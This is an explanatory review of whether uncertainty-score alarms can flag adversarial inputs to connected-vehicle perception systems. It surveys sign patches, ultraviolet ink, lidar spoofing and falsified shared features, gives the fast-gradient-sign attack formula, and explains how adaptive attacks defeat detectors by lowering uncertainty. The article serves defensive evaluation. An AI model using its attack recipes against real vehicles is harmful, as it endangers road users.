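# Can uncertainty thresholds reliably flag adversarial inputs to perception systems in connected vehicles?

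## The alarm and the attacks it is meant to catch

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, use neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to turn camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings. Someone can make the network give a wrong description by altering what the sensors receive, and an input altered for that purpose is called an adversarial input. One simple defence uses an uncertainty score, a number computed from the network's outputs that should be high when the output may be wrong. Software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. This method is appealing largely because it needs no catalogue of known attacks. Its reliability depends on whether adversarial inputs score higher than clean ones and on how often clean inputs set off the alarm.

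In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) stuck a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. They ran the images through YOLO, a widely used object detector. Down to 12 metres, YOLO detected the sign as usual because the camera could not yet capture the patch's pattern well enough. It failed in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Failure usually meant missing the sign, but a wrong label or a badly placed box also counted. In simulation, a vehicle using the same detector stopped safely at a clean sign at every speed tested from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, it missed more than half its stops at 40 km/h, even in a run where the researchers had weakened the attack by shifting the patch's brightness towards that of its surroundings.

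An alarm should have sounded at around 12 metres, but it is not obvious what it would have measured. This kind of detector produces many candidate boxes, gives each a confidence score, and discards those below a cut-off, which was 0.3 in this test. If the sign's box is discarded, an alarm that uses only the remaining boxes has no information about the sign. The discarded candidates hold more information, but Wu and colleagues point out that attacked signs and ordinary spurious boxes both tend to get low confidence, so lowering the cut-off enough to recover the sign also brings back false objects.

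### What perception software puts out

Perception networks produce other outputs besides boxes. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks and defences, also describes semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian to each pixel of the image. Other networks trace lane lines, or draw map elements such as road edges and crossings while the vehicle drives. Route planning and steering use these outputs more or less directly. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that there is little human oversight between perception and control, so a perception error can affect braking or steering.

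A segmentation network can supply an uncertainty for every pixel, and a detector can supply one for every box. An alarm about the whole frame needs a single number, so designers have to choose how to combine these values. Averaging them can easily hide the effect of a patch that covers a small part of the image.

A connected vehicle can also receive what other cars and roadside units perceive. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, sort such systems by what they share. Vehicles may share raw sensor data, which preserves the most information but takes the most bandwidth, or finished detection boxes, which are compact but lose detail. Most current designs share features, the grids of numbers that a network computes partway between the raw data and the boxes. The receiving car merges these with its own features and runs the last stage of detection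 on the result. Maps can come from outside as well. Deng and colleagues describe detailed road maps, stored on a server, that vehicles update with their own observations.

### Where attacks get in

The oldest attacks in the research literature change pixels directly. The attacker looks for an altered image x̃ close to the original x, with closeness defined by a budget ε:

‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p selects the way of measuring distance. Under the most common choice, the maximum norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, so with values from 0 to 255 and ε = 4 the change is hard for a person to see. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then moves every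 pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the error and ∇L its gradient. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, repeats this update in small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each step. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

Pixel attacks are easy to run on a dataset, which is one reason so many studies report results on them. On the road, they would require access to the image stream inside the car, which Wu and colleagues assume their attacker lacks. Pixel attacks are therefore more useful for stress-testing the alarm than for predicting what a vehicle will encounter.

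Patches and lights work from outside the car. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, painted signs with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. In low light, the attack caused signs to be misread in 98.31% of cases. But an attack that works on a research model may not work on a car on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in three runs out of three.

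Part of the reason seems to be that some cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign on record even when the researchers removed it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. The alarm may therefore have many attacked frames in which to catch a hidden sign, but only one in which to catch a false sign.

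Laser scanners, or lidar, build a three-dimensional cloud of points from reflected pulses, and a roadside attacker can send false pulses back. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated such attacks on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. In the injection attack, a recorded car's points are placed in empty space 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle. In the removal attack, most or all of the points vanish from a wedge of the scan around a real car. With a wedge 20 degrees wide, all nine detectors tested lost the real car in at least 94% of cases. Injection succeeded in at most 54% of cases, but for most detectors at least a fifth of the phantom cars had a confidence above 0.7. An alarm triggered by low confidence would probably miss these.

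The simulation follows published measurements of spoofing hardware, but nobody has yet repeated these rankings with a real laser. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider it still difficult to spoof an object within 5 metres of a modern scanner. They add that a moving phantom at medium range can be enough to make the vehicle brake hard, because the software that predicts other cars' paths may extend the phantom's track into a collision course.

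Attackers can also falsify the messages that vehicles share, without manipulating light. In the attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the attacker controls a participating vehicle with a valid identity, so checking who sent a message does not help. The vehicle sends features that shift a real car's apparent position by about half a metre per frame. Each shift is small enough to stay below the limits of existing defences, but over many frames the car seems to drift into the victim's lane. Deng and colleagues describe similar attacks on shared maps, in which some attackers tamper with updates on their way to the map server and others invent crowds of fake drivers to simulate a traffic jam.

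### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the trained weights. Attackers without access to the system can still develop an attack on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target, which is how Wang and colleagues attacked the commercial cars.

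In shared perception, it is fairly realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the network. Cars that exchange features often run the same network, so an attacker who owns one of them can inspect a copy.

An attacker's knowledge of the alarm is separate from their knowledge of the perception network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a detector is running. One with limited knowledge knows the scheme and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. One with perfect knowledge has the detector's parameters and tries to get past both it and the network. An attacker who designs the input to pass the alarm is called adaptive. An experiment can give the attacker every weight of the perception network without revealing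 the alarm. The attack can then accurately be called white-box, but the result does not measure how the alarm performs against an adaptive attacker, who also tries to keep the uncertainty low. NIST counts adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting, which is a sensible standard for testing, but not every published test has followed it.

### The alarm as a rule

Written out, the alarm is one line. Let s(x) be the uncertainty score of input x and τ the threshold:

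raise the alarm if s(x) > τ

Suppose someone runs this rule on 200 attacked frames and 10,000 clean ones and gets the following invented counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked frames | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean frames | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacked frames that the alarm flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of clean frames that it flags, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. With a higher τ, the alarm flags fewer frames of both kinds, so lowering the false-alarm rate generally lowers the detection rate too. Neither rate therefore means much alone. Zhang, Zhang and Mao report both for their own defence against shifted cars, which looks for anomalies in shared features and detects 58 to 84% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

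The alarm catches four in five attacks, but only 160 of the 660 alarms in the table, about a quarter, occur on attacked frames. That share would be much smaller on a real road, where attacks would be far rarer than one frame in fifty.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as τ varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three attacked inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked input scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that attacked inputs tend to look more certain than clean ones.

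An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If a tenth of clean frames, perhaps those with heavy glare, score above every attacked frame and the rest score below every attacked frame, the AUROC is 0.9. But any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags that tenth of clean frames, a false-alarm rate few drivers would tolerate.

### Wrong, unusual or attacked

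An alarm of this kind could be meant to detect a wrong output, an unusual input, or an input that someone has tampered with. People easily confuse these conditions, even though one often occurs without the others.

An ordinary detector sometimes misses a normal sign for a frame or two, so its output can be wrong even when the input is neither unusual nor attacked. A detector can also read an attacked sign correctly, as happened when the patched stop sign was 15 metres away. Anyone evaluating an alarm has to decide whether not flagging those frames counts as a miss.

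Uncertainty scores are most directly related to whether the output is wrong, but they can miss errors, as with the phantom cars detected with confidence above 0.7. They are less closely related to whether the input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty reflects doubt about which of its known labels fits, not whether the input belongs with the training data. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane shares a feature the network uses to tell them apart. Measuring how far an input lies from the training data inside the network does not reliably fix this. In one of their tests, which used small general photographs rather than driving data, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown pictures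 of dogs. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

An uncertainty threshold can miss tampering because an attacked input need not be unusual. Developers of lidar detectors commonly paste recorded cars into other scans to get more training examples, and a phantom car made of replayed laser points looks much like one of those pasted cars. In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this resemblance is why detectors that do better on the standard benchmark are often easier to deceive with phantoms.

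Most uncertain inputs are not attacks. NIST cites a commercial detector of phishing websites that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, or about 2%. That figure leaves out any attacks that the detector judged with confidence, and the share may differ for vehicle perception systems.

The alarm can be useful as a general safety device if slowing down is safe and does not happen too often, since a car about to miss a stop sign should slow down whatever the cause. It is less useful when the right response depends on the cause. A car in fog should probably rely more on what its neighbours report, while a car whose neighbour is sending falsified features should stop using that neighbour's data. A high uncertainty score alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations.

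## How perception models compute uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A traffic-sign classifier might give 0.90 to "stop", 0.07 to "yield" and 0.03 to "no entry". A segmentation network produces such a list for every pixel, and a detector produces class scores for every candidate box. Most uncertainty scores summarise these lists. Some use only one list per input, while others compare lists from repeated runs of one network or from several networks.

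The network's output values are probabilities only in a loose sense. Training rewards the network for giving high values to the correct labels of the training images, so labels scored 0.90 may not be right nine times in ten on other kinds of images. An attacker who changes the predicted label also changes the values the alarm uses to compute its score.

### Scores from a single run

The simplest score uses the probability of the top class, usually called the confidence. An alarm needs a number that rises with doubt, so it takes the remainder:

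V = 1 − max pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, call V the variation ratio and compute it for every pixel of a street scene, together with two other scores. The probability margin is the gap between the two most likely classes:

M = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

A small margin means that two classes are nearly tied, so an alarm has to sound when M is low, or use 1 − M instead. Normalised entropy takes all K classes into account:

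E = −(1/ln K) Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. Dividing the entropy by ln K, where K is the number of classes, puts networks with different numbers of classes on the same scale.

The three scores always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are more. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.63, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a margin of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.87. The first prediction is therefore more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy. All three scores come from the run that the vehicle needs anyway, so they add almost no computation.

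### Stronger attacks can look more certain

Suppose the classifier receives three images of a stop sign: a clean one, one that an attacker altered only until the label changed to "yield", and one that the attacker kept altering after the label changed. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Input | Stop, yield, no entry | 1 − confidence | Margin | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
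| Clean | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Weak attack | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Strong attack | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

An alarm with an entropy threshold of 0.5 catches the weak attack but misses the strong one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any value low enough to catch the strong attack also flags the clean sign. The other two scores fail the same way.

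*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports this pattern in image classifiers. Uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack only within a range of low confidence, where the altered pixels were starting to change the predicted class. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why an attack tends to move beyond this range. Attack algorithms typically lower the probability of the current class or raise that of a chosen wrong one. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, going far enough concentrates them on the wrong class and the entropy falls, even if the attacker doesn't know that uncertainty is being monitored.

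### Scores from several runs

Developers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the network T times on the same input, and measures how much the outputs vary. If pₜₖ is the probability of class k in run t, and p̄ₖ is its average over all runs, the variance score is

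U = (1/K) Σₖ (1/T) Σₜ (pₜₖ − p̄ₖ)²

An ensemble replaces the repeated runs with M separately trained networks, each of which runs once. The networks start from different random weights and end with different weights that fit the training data about equally well. A common measure of their disagreement is mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

H is the entropy without the division by ln K. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also describes mutual information as how much less uncertain the label would become if one knew the right parameters for the model.

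The same formula works for dropout runs, with T in place of M. Smith and Gal show that the variance score is, up to a constant, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. That may explain why variance worked fairly well even though researchers had adopted it without much theory.

An example with two models and two classes is enough to show what mutual information adds. The values below are divided by ln 2 so that their maximum is 1.

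| Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) both when the models contradict each other and when both are undecided. Its entropy is the same in both cases, but mutual information is high only when the models contradict each other. The last row is a problem for the defence if the true class is the first one, because the attack has then fooled both models in the same way and there is no disagreement to measure. This can happen when an attack transfers between networks.

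The number of runs varies a lot between studies. Smith and Gal used 20 dropout runs. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), a large comparison of uncertainty methods for segmentation, used 3 to 10 runs and found that the time per image grew roughly in proportion to the number of runs.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

The two terms of the mutual-information formula correspond to a distinction that runs through this literature. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A distant upright shape of a few pixels could be a pedestrian or a post, and training on more such shapes would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A network that has never seen a horse-drawn carriage may be unsure how to label one, and examples of carriages would help. The usual accounting adds the two up:

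total uncertainty H(p̄) = aleatoric (average entropy) + epistemic (mutual information)

This way of splitting uncertainty is convenient but disputed. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that the average entropy of the models is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real noise in the data, and that it depends on which models are averaged. They also find that how well the two kinds of uncertainty separate varies substantially between familiar and unfamiliar data. A split that works on familiar data may therefore fail on the unfamiliar inputs an alarm is meant to catch.

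Smith and Gal explain why epistemic uncertainty might reveal attacks. Natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Training data determine a model's behaviour near this region, but place few constraints on how it extrapolates elsewhere. If an attack pushes an image off the manifold, models that fit the training data equally well should extrapolate differently, and mutual information should rise. Ambiguous but ordinary images should not cause this rise, because the models were trained on similar images and give similarly uncertain predictions.

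They illustrated the second half of this argument with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they blended two digits pixel by pixel, mutual information peaked partway between them, where the images looked like nothing a person would write. They also blended digits through an autoencoder, a network that had learned to generate plausible digits. Those blends were ambiguous but looked natural, and entropy rose while mutual information stayed roughly flat.

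Smith and Gal present the idea that adversarial inputs lie far from ordinary data as a hypothesis. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) offers some theoretical support by proving that, under two conditions, an idealised Bayesian neural network cannot have adversarial examples. Such a network averages over all the weights that are plausible given the data, which Monte Carlo dropout only approximates. In experiments on digit images, Smith and Gal found "holes" where a dropout network confidently labelled meaningless images, including one that it classified as a 2. Even a small ensemble of dropout networks reduced the problem, but they stress that such an ensemble is not guaranteed to capture all of the uncertainty.

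The assumption that models will disagree about adversarial inputs seems weaker for phantom cars made of replayed laser points, because lidar models trained on scenes with cars pasted into them will probably make similar predictions about the phantoms.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because the term subtracted from that entropy is never negative. If an ensemble's average for the strong attack above is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), its normalised mutual information is at most 0.10, however the individual predictions vary. So when an attack produces a very confident average, the individual predictions can't disagree much. Such an attack can still be detected if clean images have even lower mutual information.

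### Early tests on photographs

The tests that made this approach popular used general photographs rather than driving data. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran a 12-layer network 50 times, with dropout on, for each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the variance of the network's outputs as one score. A second score, density, measured how close the image's features in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the predicted label. A detector combining both scores reached an overall AUROC of 0.855, which was impressive at the time but is little evidence of how well a threshold on uncertainty alone would work.

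When an iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty was higher than for the original photograph in 83.4% of cases, but this fell to 4.0% when the attack continued well past that point. The detector combining uncertainty and density still reached an AUROC of 0.954 on this stronger attack, probably mostly because of density, which fell in 98.8% of cases.

Feinman and colleagues probably made detection easier in two ways. They trained the combined detector on examples of the same four kinds of attack that they used to test it, and they attacked only photographs that the network had classified correctly. The second choice makes sense from an attacker's point of view, but it leaves out the ordinary errors that an alarm on the road would encounter. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, later defeated the detector with an attack that also lowered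 the uncertainty.

Smith and Gal tried a harder dataset of full-size photographs of cats and dogs. They attacked a ResNet, a widely used image network, with three methods, and compared the attacked photographs with clean ones and with ones corrupted by random noise. For two of the attacks, with a pixel budget of 5:

| Attack | Entropy, one run | Entropy, 20 dropout runs | Mutual information, 20 dropout runs |
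|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Single-step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

These are AUROC values, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Mutual information did best, but at 0.728 it still rated the clean input as more uncertain than the adversarial one in more than a quarter of pairs. It was close to useless against the single-step attack, and its score fell to 0.497 when Smith and Gal counted only the attacks that changed the label.

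The entropy of the averaged dropout runs was far worse than guessing at detecting the iterative attack. In about 93% of pairs, the attacked photograph had lower entropy than the clean one, as with the strong attack in the stop-sign example. Flagging unusually low entropy instead would give an AUROC of 0.93 on this test, but it would flag the clearest clean photographs first, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping the attack earlier.

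Smith and Gal's set-up may have limited what mutual information could show, because they applied dropout only to the final layers, which they had retrained, and kept the earlier ones fixed. All 20 runs therefore started from the same features, which the attack had already distorted, and any variation came from the final layers. They did not consider dropout alone a convincing defence, but hoped that better approximations would be more effective.

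The best uncertainty score depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares scores using CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones. Mutual information, which measures disagreement within the ensemble, was better for recognising unfamiliar images, while top-class confidence was better for picking out misclassified familiar ones. Misclassifications come from ambiguous images as well as from gaps in what the model has learned, and mutual information leaves out the ambiguity.

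### Boxes and evidence

Class probabilities do not describe where an object is. Some detectors therefore predict a variance σ² for each box coordinate alongside the coordinate μ itself. During training, the penalty for a true position b is

L = (b − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a position error, but the second term adds a penalty that grows with σ². The total is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error for that kind of object. The network therefore learns to predict larger variances for distant or half-hidden cars, whose boxes tend to be less accurate. Computing this score takes one run of the network, and it mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. A false object that resembles a nearby, clearly visible car may well get a small variance.

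Running the model several times can add an epistemic part to the uncertainty estimate. If three runs place the left edge of a box at pixels 100, 104 and 108, the variance between runs is 10.7. If each run also predicts a variance of 4, the total is 14.7. The software must first match the boxes that belong to the same object across runs, and an object missing from one run has no position to compare in that run. An attack that makes a sign vanish in half the runs could leave the remaining boxes close together, so the alarm should also count how often each object appears.

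Evidential networks try to express lack of knowledge in one run. In the common version, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class instead of a probability, and the uncertainty is

u = K / (K + Σₖ eₖ)

With three classes and no evidence, the uncertainty score u is 1. With 27 units of evidence for "stop" and none for the others, u is 0.10. With 15 units each for "stop" and "yield", u is 0.09 even though the two classes are tied, because the score measures the amount of evidence, not whether it conflicts. An attack can raise the evidence because it is an output of the network. If an altered sign produces 97 units for "yield", u falls to 0.03.

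A related design assigns belief to sets of classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, built for a racing car to recognise seven road layouts, from a straight to a hard left or right turn. The network might assign a belief of 0.6 to "medium or hard left" and 0.4 to "medium left". Splitting the shared belief equally gives probabilities of 0.7 for medium left and 0.3 for hard left, which are used to compute entropy as usual. On 268 images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing turns, entropy was clearly higher than on ordinary images, and the car's software used it to reduce speed. An ordinary network stayed more confident on average. However, the images were ambiguous by accident rather than optimised to mislead the network.

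| Score | Model runs per input | Uncertainty it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence, margin, entropy | 1 | both kinds mixed |
| Dropout variance | T | epistemic |
| Mutual information | T dropout runs, or 1 for each of M models | epistemic |
| Predicted box variance | 1 | aleatoric |
| Evidential uncertainty u | 1 | epistemic, as learned in training |

### From pixels to one score

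The usual way to combine pixel scores is to take their mean. In the simplest detector that Maag and colleagues consider, this is the mean entropy over all N pixels:

Ē = (1/N) Σ E(pixel)

The street scenes were resized to 512 by 1,024 pixels, so a patch covering 1% of the image is about 72 pixels wide and 72 high. If the entropy is 0.1 everywhere and the patch raises it to 0.8 in the area it covers, the image mean rises from 0.100 to 0.107. Ordinary scenes probably differ from one another by more than 0.007, because some contain more bicycles, fences and distant pedestrians. Averaging does not dilute a pixel attack spread over the whole image in this way, since such an attack can change the mean entropy as much as it changes the entropy of individual pixels.

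Other ways of combining pixel uncertainties respond more strongly to a small patch. Averaging only the most uncertain tenth of the pixels gives 0.17 in this example. Sliding a window across the image and taking the highest window average gives 0.8 if the window fits inside the patch. But clean images also have small regions of high uncertainty, typically along object edges, so their highest window average may also be high.

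Averaging only the pixels above a cut-off also gives 0.8, but this score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a cut-off of 0.7 and two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65, only the first counts and the score is 0.9. If both pixels rise by 0.1, the second also counts and the score falls to 0.875. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) identified this flaw in a comparison of aggregation methods, and this method ranked last overall in its tests for unfamiliar images.

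Those tests covered ten datasets, most of them medical or biological. The plain mean performed close to random guessing on six of them. The most reliable methods were averages for each predicted class, excluding the background, and a statistical model that learned which combinations of scores are normal for familiar images. The highest-window method did better than the mean on a test with unfamiliar microorganisms, where the uncertainty formed compact clusters, and would be expected to do better on an adversarial patch too.

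In the one driving test, Guarino and colleagues trained a network on scenes from a video game and then showed it real streets from Cityscapes, a standard set of German city images. Unlike in the other tests, the plain mean was competitive, which makes sense because the change from game to reality affects the whole image. A score for how much of the uncertainty lies along sharp edges separated the two sets especially well because the real streets produced blurrier uncertainty maps.

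Smith and Ferrie studied only driving scenes, and compared scores over the whole image with scores over patches. They tentatively preferred whole-image scores, although the best choice depended heavily on the dataset, network and task. Mutual information was clearly the best measure for detecting Cityscapes images with an added object of an unknown class. This result is somewhat surprising for the whole-image score, because an added object is also a local change. Perhaps uncertainty at the edges in ordinary street scenes already gives some patches high scores, so another high-scoring patch is hard to distinguish.

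Neither study tested adversarial inputs, so their rankings are only a starting point for choosing an alarm. Per-class averages, which did well for Guarino and colleagues, may be especially vulnerable to attack because they depend on the predicted labels. Suppose a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels and an attack raises the entropy there from 0.1 to 0.8. If the network still labels those pixels as a pedestrian, the average for that class rises sharply. If it labels them as road, they are averaged with perhaps 200,000 confident road pixels, and the road average rises by only about 0.007.

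## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

An uncertainty score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, τ. The usual method for setting τ needs no attacked inputs. Developers keep some clean frames out of the network's training data as a calibration set and compute each frame's score. They choose the share of clean frames they can tolerate flagging, α, and set τ so that only this share of the calibration scores lies above it. The vehicle then applies τ unchanged on the road.

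Suppose the score is entropy, the calibration set has 1,000 frames and α is 5%. Developers sort the scores and take roughly the 50th highest as the threshold τ. If that is 0.42, every later frame with an entropy above 0.42 raises the alarm. Calibrating on training images would make τ too low, because networks tend to be more certain about them. Leaving out frames that the network gets wrong would also make τ too low, because many of those frames have high scores.

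### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns this recipe into a guarantee that holds for any score. With n calibration frames, the rule is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, τ = the k-th lowest calibration score

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, k is 951, and the 951st-lowest score is the 50th highest. The guarantee for a new clean frame X is

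P(s(X) > τ) ≤ α

If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds τ only in the top 50 places, so the probability of exceeding τ is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same test as a p-value. For a score that rises with doubt, it is

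p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 12 of the 1,000 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, p is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. This is below 0.05, so the alarm sounds.

The guarantee requires the calibration frames and the new clean frames to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and both conditions are hard to meet in driving. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 consecutive frames at 10 per second cover only 100 seconds of one road and hold far less information than 1,000 frames from different drives. The distribution also changes with weather and place, which can push the false-alarm rate well above α.

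Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only clean frames and sets no minimum detection rate. A threshold can satisfy it exactly and still miss every attack that scores lower than a clean image, as the strong attack in the stop-sign example does.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, and a manufacturer typically has only one. As Bates and colleagues point out, an unlucky set can give a threshold that flags too many clean inputs for as long as it stays in use. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the exact spread. For a score without ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution:

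false-alarm rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

With 1,000 calibration frames and α = 5%, the true false-alarm rate lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 100 frames, the range widens to between 1.6% and 9.9%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found a similar widening on synthetic data, large enough that the average rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one calibration set.

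The effect of an unlucky calibration draw does not average out over a long drive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that one draw of the calibration set fixes the p-value that each later score will receive. If τ is too low, it is too low for every frame in every car with the same software.

Developers can be more certain that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit if they raise τ. In the example with 1,000 frames, setting τ at the 39th-highest score instead of the 50th gives about 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. However, the higher threshold misses attacks that score between the two values. Bates and colleagues constructed a stricter guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, and they also found that stronger guarantees sometimes reduce detection.

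An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in particular conditions. If a tenth of driving takes place at night, an alarm that flags half of all night frames and no day frames has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Separate thresholds for day and night would fix this case, but each needs its own calibration set, and someone has to think of the categories in advance.

Contaminated calibration data cause the opposite problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the calibration data tend to make the test raise too few alarms. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 frames came from a faulty recording and have the 50 highest scores. Then τ is the lowest of those 50 scores, and no ordinary calibration frame reaches it. The false-alarm rate looks very low, but the alarm misses attacks that score lower than the faulty frames.

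### Choosing τ on the test data

In some evaluations, τ is instead chosen by trying many thresholds on labelled test data and reporting the one with the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate. This overstates the detector's performance because the best of many thresholds looks good partly by chance. If the score is pure noise and is tested on 20 attacked and 20 clean frames, the best threshold will have a detection rate 17 percentage points above its false-alarm rate on average, although the real difference is zero. With 100 frames of each kind, the average gap is still 8 points.

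A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but the threshold is still tuned to the attacks in that set. If an attacker runs the optimisation for longer, the scores may cross τ. Developers should therefore fix τ before they look at the test data, and preferably test it on kinds of attack they didn't use to choose it.

Maximising the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate also does not account for how rare attacks are. A threshold with 90% detection and 30% false alarms has a gap of 60 points, while one with 50% detection and 0.1% false alarms has a gap of 49.9. This criterion selects the first, although it would flag 300 times as many clean frames.

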